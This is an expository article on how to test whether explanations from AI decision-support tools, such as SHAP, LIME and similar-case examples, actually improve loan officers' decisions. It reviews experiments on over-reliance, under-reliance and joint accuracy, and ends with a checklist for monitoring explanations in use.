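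Some of this drop occurred because people had just learned they had done badly. The test was also demanding, since most questions required people to give the predicted risk to within a fifth of the scale. Because everybody saw the explanations before the test, the study doesn't show whether SHAP helped people to predict. It does show that ratings collected right after people read an explanation, as they are in most studies, are likely to be too high.

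Writing an explanation in their own words sharply lowered the supervised group's ratings but hardly affected those of the online group, who spent less time on it. Chromik and colleagues think the exercise works only if people are willing to make the effort. Seeing their results affected both groups' ratings, and most participants agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. The practice question in the loan explanation could also help an applicant judge hers, if she is shown the correct answer and the steps straight afterwards.

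Ratings also can't reveal the problem Xuan and colleagues found with easy explanations, because readers don't notice when they infer too much from an explanation. Comments are more useful than ratings because they can point to something the builder can fix. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ten participants wanted to know why particular features of a loan application had the weights they did. Several participants in the insulin study couldn't tell what a highlighted factor meant. A bank could collect such comments in a pilot and rewrite the explanation before paying for a full simulation test.

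## Testing whether people make better decisions

A simulation test measures only whether people can predict the model's decisions, so a loan officer can score perfectly and still miss the model's mistakes. To catch them, she needs knowledge about borrowers that the model lacks, and she has to trust that knowledge over the explanation. The bank therefore needs a separate test, in which people make the actual decisions with the AI's help and the bank compares those decisions with what the borrowers later did.

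### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong outputs that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of its right outputs that they reject. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Suppose two groups of loan officers see different explanations and decide the same 100 applications, and the AI is right on 80 of them. With only two possible decisions, officers are correct whenever they reject a wrong output and make an error whenever they reject a right one.

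| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 78 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 93% | 82% |
| Under-reliance | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 40% |
| Joint accuracy | 78 + 5 = 83% | 74 + 12 = 86% |

The first group agrees with the AI more often but makes worse decisions, so a bank that judged its explanations by how often officers accepted the model's advice would choose the worse explanation.

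The ranking also depends on how good the AI is:

joint accuracy = share of outputs that are right × share of those followed + share that are wrong × share of those rejected

If the groups behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, the first group would score about 94 per cent and the second 91. Both would do worse than someone who always followed the AI. The two groups would score the same if the AI were right 87.5 per cent of the time, so an explanation that encourages doubt can improve decisions with one model but worsen them once a more accurate model replaces it.

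The choice of comparison matters when researchers measure how accurate people are with an AI's help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the best team. The people in those studies would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. Bansal and colleagues reserve the term complementary performance for a team that is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

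Over-reliance also has a weakness as a measure. An officer who would have approved a bad borrower anyway counts as over-relying if the model approved him too, even though it didn't change her mind. Researchers can identify such cases by recording people's own decisions before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which did this. Suppose the first group had been right by themselves about 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes. They then gave up nine of those answers and kept five, so their relative self-reliance, the share of these correct answers they kept, is 5 ÷ 14, or 36 per cent. Relative AI reliance is measured on cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

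Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. If an experiment leaves out under-reliance, any explanation can look good simply by making people rely on the AI less.

### Examples that made people doubt the AI

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examines how people decide to overrule an AI. Half of the 26 participants judged from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had. After five practice cases with feedback, participants decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same 16 with an AI's predictions while saying their thoughts aloud.

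They saw LIME's feature attributions for eight of these cases. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

| Correct decisions | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People and AI, with features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People and AI, with examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

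Examples significantly improved people's decisions about professions compared with working alone, while the improvement for incomes narrowly missed statistical significance. Features made no significant difference to either.

Most of the gap between features and examples comes from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants made 78 such decisions with each form of explanation. With features, they got 16 right, down from 31 when they judged the same cases on their own. With examples, the number fell only from 38 to 34.

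The recordings suggest why. When participants saw that the AI had also been wrong about both similar people, most became eager to find reasons against its prediction, and some also dropped their own first answer. The AI was wrong about both similar people in 23 of the 78 cases. Participants got 20 of those 23 right, but only 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong about both similar people when its prediction was correct, so this signal gave no false alarms.

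Features rarely gave such a clear warning. They also interfered with people's own judgement, especially when shown as highlights on a biography. One participant said the highlights made them "think less". In ten cases, people working on biographies gave up a correct answer after seeing highlights, and in four of those they followed the AI even though they disagreed with the explanation. Participants didn't notice which form of explanation was helping them. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred features had done better with examples.

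The result is less impressive than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues chose six wrong predictions out of 16 so that there would be enough mistakes to study, but their models were normally right 80.8 per cent of the time for incomes and 75.4 per cent for professions. If the AI had been right that often, and people had responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, the formula above puts their accuracy with examples at about 81 and 76 per cent, about the same as the AI alone. Thinking aloud probably also made participants look at the explanations more carefully than usual, and nearly three quarters of them used machine learning tools often or called themselves experts.

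### Examples that made people believe it

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found nearly the opposite with 274 people, about half of them psychology students. Participants named the species of bird in 12 pictures using reference images, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. One group got no explanation, while the others got SHAP highlights, the two most similar training images, or those images with highlights. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds.

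| Explanation | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

No kind of explanation helped people make better decisions than the AI's suggestion alone. Taken together, the two groups that saw examples switched to the AI's right answers significantly more often than the group that saw only highlights. But they also kept their own right answers significantly less often than people who saw no explanation. Examples made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

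The same people then guessed the AI's suggestion for four new pictures from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both example images showed the species it had chosen, people with examples guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people with highlights. So examples made the AI's mistakes easier both to predict and to accept. This isn't strong evidence about understanding, since two pictures of the chosen species nearly give away the answer. Casolin and colleagues also doubt that participants knew why the AI had chosen that species.

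Similar cases exposed the AI's mistakes in one study and hid them in the other, and the most likely reason is that only one study labelled the cases. Chen and colleagues labelled each one with the AI's prediction and the true answer, so people could see how the AI had done on similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left the labels out to keep the amount of information equal across groups, and without a label, a similar bird can only support the AI's suggestion. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment varied the labels and the two also differed in their tasks and participants. But it also fits the insulin experiment, where examples led people to follow wrong advice more often.

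If the bank shows a loan officer a similar applicant who repaid although the model predicted she would default, the officer has a reason to be careful. Showing only that a similar applicant was also refused gives the officer no such reason.

### What people already know about the task

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran the same experiment on a task people knew something about and one they mostly didn't. In the first, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Everyone judged 32 cases, giving their own answer before seeing the model's. A control group saw no explanations, and the other groups saw general feature importance, feature contributions for the single case, nearest neighbours or counterfactuals.

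The results differed greatly between the tasks. In the forest task, many of the explanations didn't help people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain or trust it to the right degree. In the reoffending task, feature contributions helped most. Chen and colleagues note that the neighbours in this study were always cases that the model had got right, so people couldn't have used them to tell when it might be wrong.

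It makes sense that the usefulness of feature explanations would depend on the reader's knowledge. An attribution describes what the model relied on, and readers need their own idea of what should count before they can object. A loan officer who sees that time in the job weighed heavily in a decision may know that the applicant's whole industry hires on yearly contracts. Someone who knows nothing about spruce has no grounds for objecting to the weight a model gives altitude.

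A similar past case marked as an AI mistake is easier for readers to use, and Chen and colleagues expected such cases to help people with little knowledge most. Their five weakest participants improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent accuracy with examples. But people chosen for a low score on 16 questions usually do somewhat better next time, whatever they see. Copying the AI would have given these five 62.5 per cent.

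### What the pooled results say

Because these experiments contradict each other, it helps to combine their results. The newest analysis specifically of explanations, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 33 studies in which people chose between options. People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but nearly all of that benefit came from the advice. They did better than people who got the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gain of a little over one point.

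Even that may overstate the gain. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment, and the gain was largest in the studies with the highest risk. Without those studies, the gain falls to 0.07, and the interval includes zero.

The form of explanation made no clear difference either. Haag's estimates are 0.11 for features, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Haag gives no separate estimate for rules because he grouped Anchors with counterfactuals. These averages also combine quite different designs. "Examples" includes neighbours shown with and without labels, so a helpful version and a harmful one could cancel out.

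Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Across 370 comparisons, they did worse on average, and explanations didn't change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that the typical one had no practice trials and never told participants whether they had been right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI team did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the team did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

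Lack of feedback is a plausible reason for some of the disappointing results, because people can't learn when an AI is reliable if they never see the outcomes. But only 24 of the comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback to test its effect. Studies with feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 along with two other ways of slowing people down: making them wait for the AI's answer and showing it only on request. These measures, which they call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the system less because it took more effort to use.

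Deciding first may also make people reluctant to abandon their own answer. Everyone in the bird experiment answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and when their answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched at most half of the time. No group saw the suggestion straight away, so the experiment can't show how much of this reluctance came from the procedure.

Participants in an experiment get feedback within seconds, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To give loan officers faster feedback, the bank could have them practice on old loans with known outcomes, including some that the model gets wrong.

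Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions among the measures that improved reliance, and feature attributions, examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty among those that had no effect. Each entry rests on only a few experiments, so the list is more useful as a source of ideas to test than as a ranking.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

The experiments may have tested explanations on tasks where they had little chance of helping. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI draws its route through a maze, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many of the earlier experiments that the paper lists instead gave people feature importances for predictions about income, lending or reoffending, and feature importances can't establish whether such predictions are correct.

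Whether people should check an AI's decision depends on what the check costs, as well as on whether they can do it. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $500 on average and the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Following it blindly then loses an average of $100 per case. If a thorough check takes $150 of an officer's time, it isn't worth doing, even if it would catch every mistake. An explanation that cut the cost of the check to $30 would make it worthwhile. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to use, and people engaged with them more when good performance paid better.

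Some parts of a loan decision are easy to check. If the refused applicant reads that the model used a debt of 10 and she owes only 6, she can send in a statement to correct the figure, which raises her score to 30. She would not have discovered the error from an explanation that only named debt as the main reason. But nobody can use an explanation to verify in advance whether she will repay.

The claim that explanations help *only* by letting people verify the AI's answer is slightly too strong. The labelled neighbours didn't let people do this, since copying their true answers would have been right 63 per cent of the time for incomes and 60 per cent for professions. But they showed people that the AI was unreliable on similar cases, which can be useful when the answer can't be verified.

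### A checklist for an explanation in use

An explanation that did well in a trial can still fail at work, where officers are busier and the model changes. To find out, the bank needs a comparison, so a randomly chosen share of cases should show the model's output without the explanation. For every case, it should log:

- the officer's own decision, made before the output appears
- the model's output and version
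- which explanation appeared, and whether the officer opened it
- the final decision and the time it took
- the outcome, once there is one

Since refused applicants have no outcome, the bank should also mix in old applications whose outcomes it knows. It needs many that the model gets wrong, because an over-reliance rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 21 points with 20 such cases, and still about 7 points with 200. Including so many errors will make the model look worse than it is, so the bank should use the formula for joint accuracy to adjust the results to the model's normal error rate.

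| Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Officers give up more of their own right answers when the explanation is on the screen |
| Under-reliance | They reject more right outputs, perhaps because they quarrel with one small weight |
| Nobody uses it | Officers seldom open it, or decide the same way with and without it |
| It misstates the model | Changing the case as the explanation suggests doesn't have the stated effect |
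| It harms some people | Average accuracy holds up, but falls for new staff or for one kind of applicant |
| It has gone out of date | The figures shift after a change to the model |

The fourth failure is easy to overlook when the model's output is right. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study with 136 people, found that flawed explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with it. The bank should therefore check explanations separately from outputs.

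The bank should also decide what would count as failure before it looks at the results. A reasonable rule is to withdraw the explanation from officers' screens if the 95 per cent interval for its effect on joint accuracy lies entirely below zero. Where following a wrong output does serious harm, the bank should also withdraw the explanation if over-reliance has clearly risen and joint accuracy hasn't, without waiting for a larger sample. An explanation that changes nothing can stay if it serves another purpose, such as helping staff answer applicants' questions, but the bank shouldn't cite it as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

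A bank does not need an experiment to decide whether to withdraw a false explanation. Suppose a refusal letter tells an applicant that she would be approved if she reduced her debt to a certain amount. If she does so, nothing else changes and the model refuses her again, the bank should stop sending that advice the same day. It still has to give refused applicants their reasons, so it needs a correct explanation ready as a replacement.
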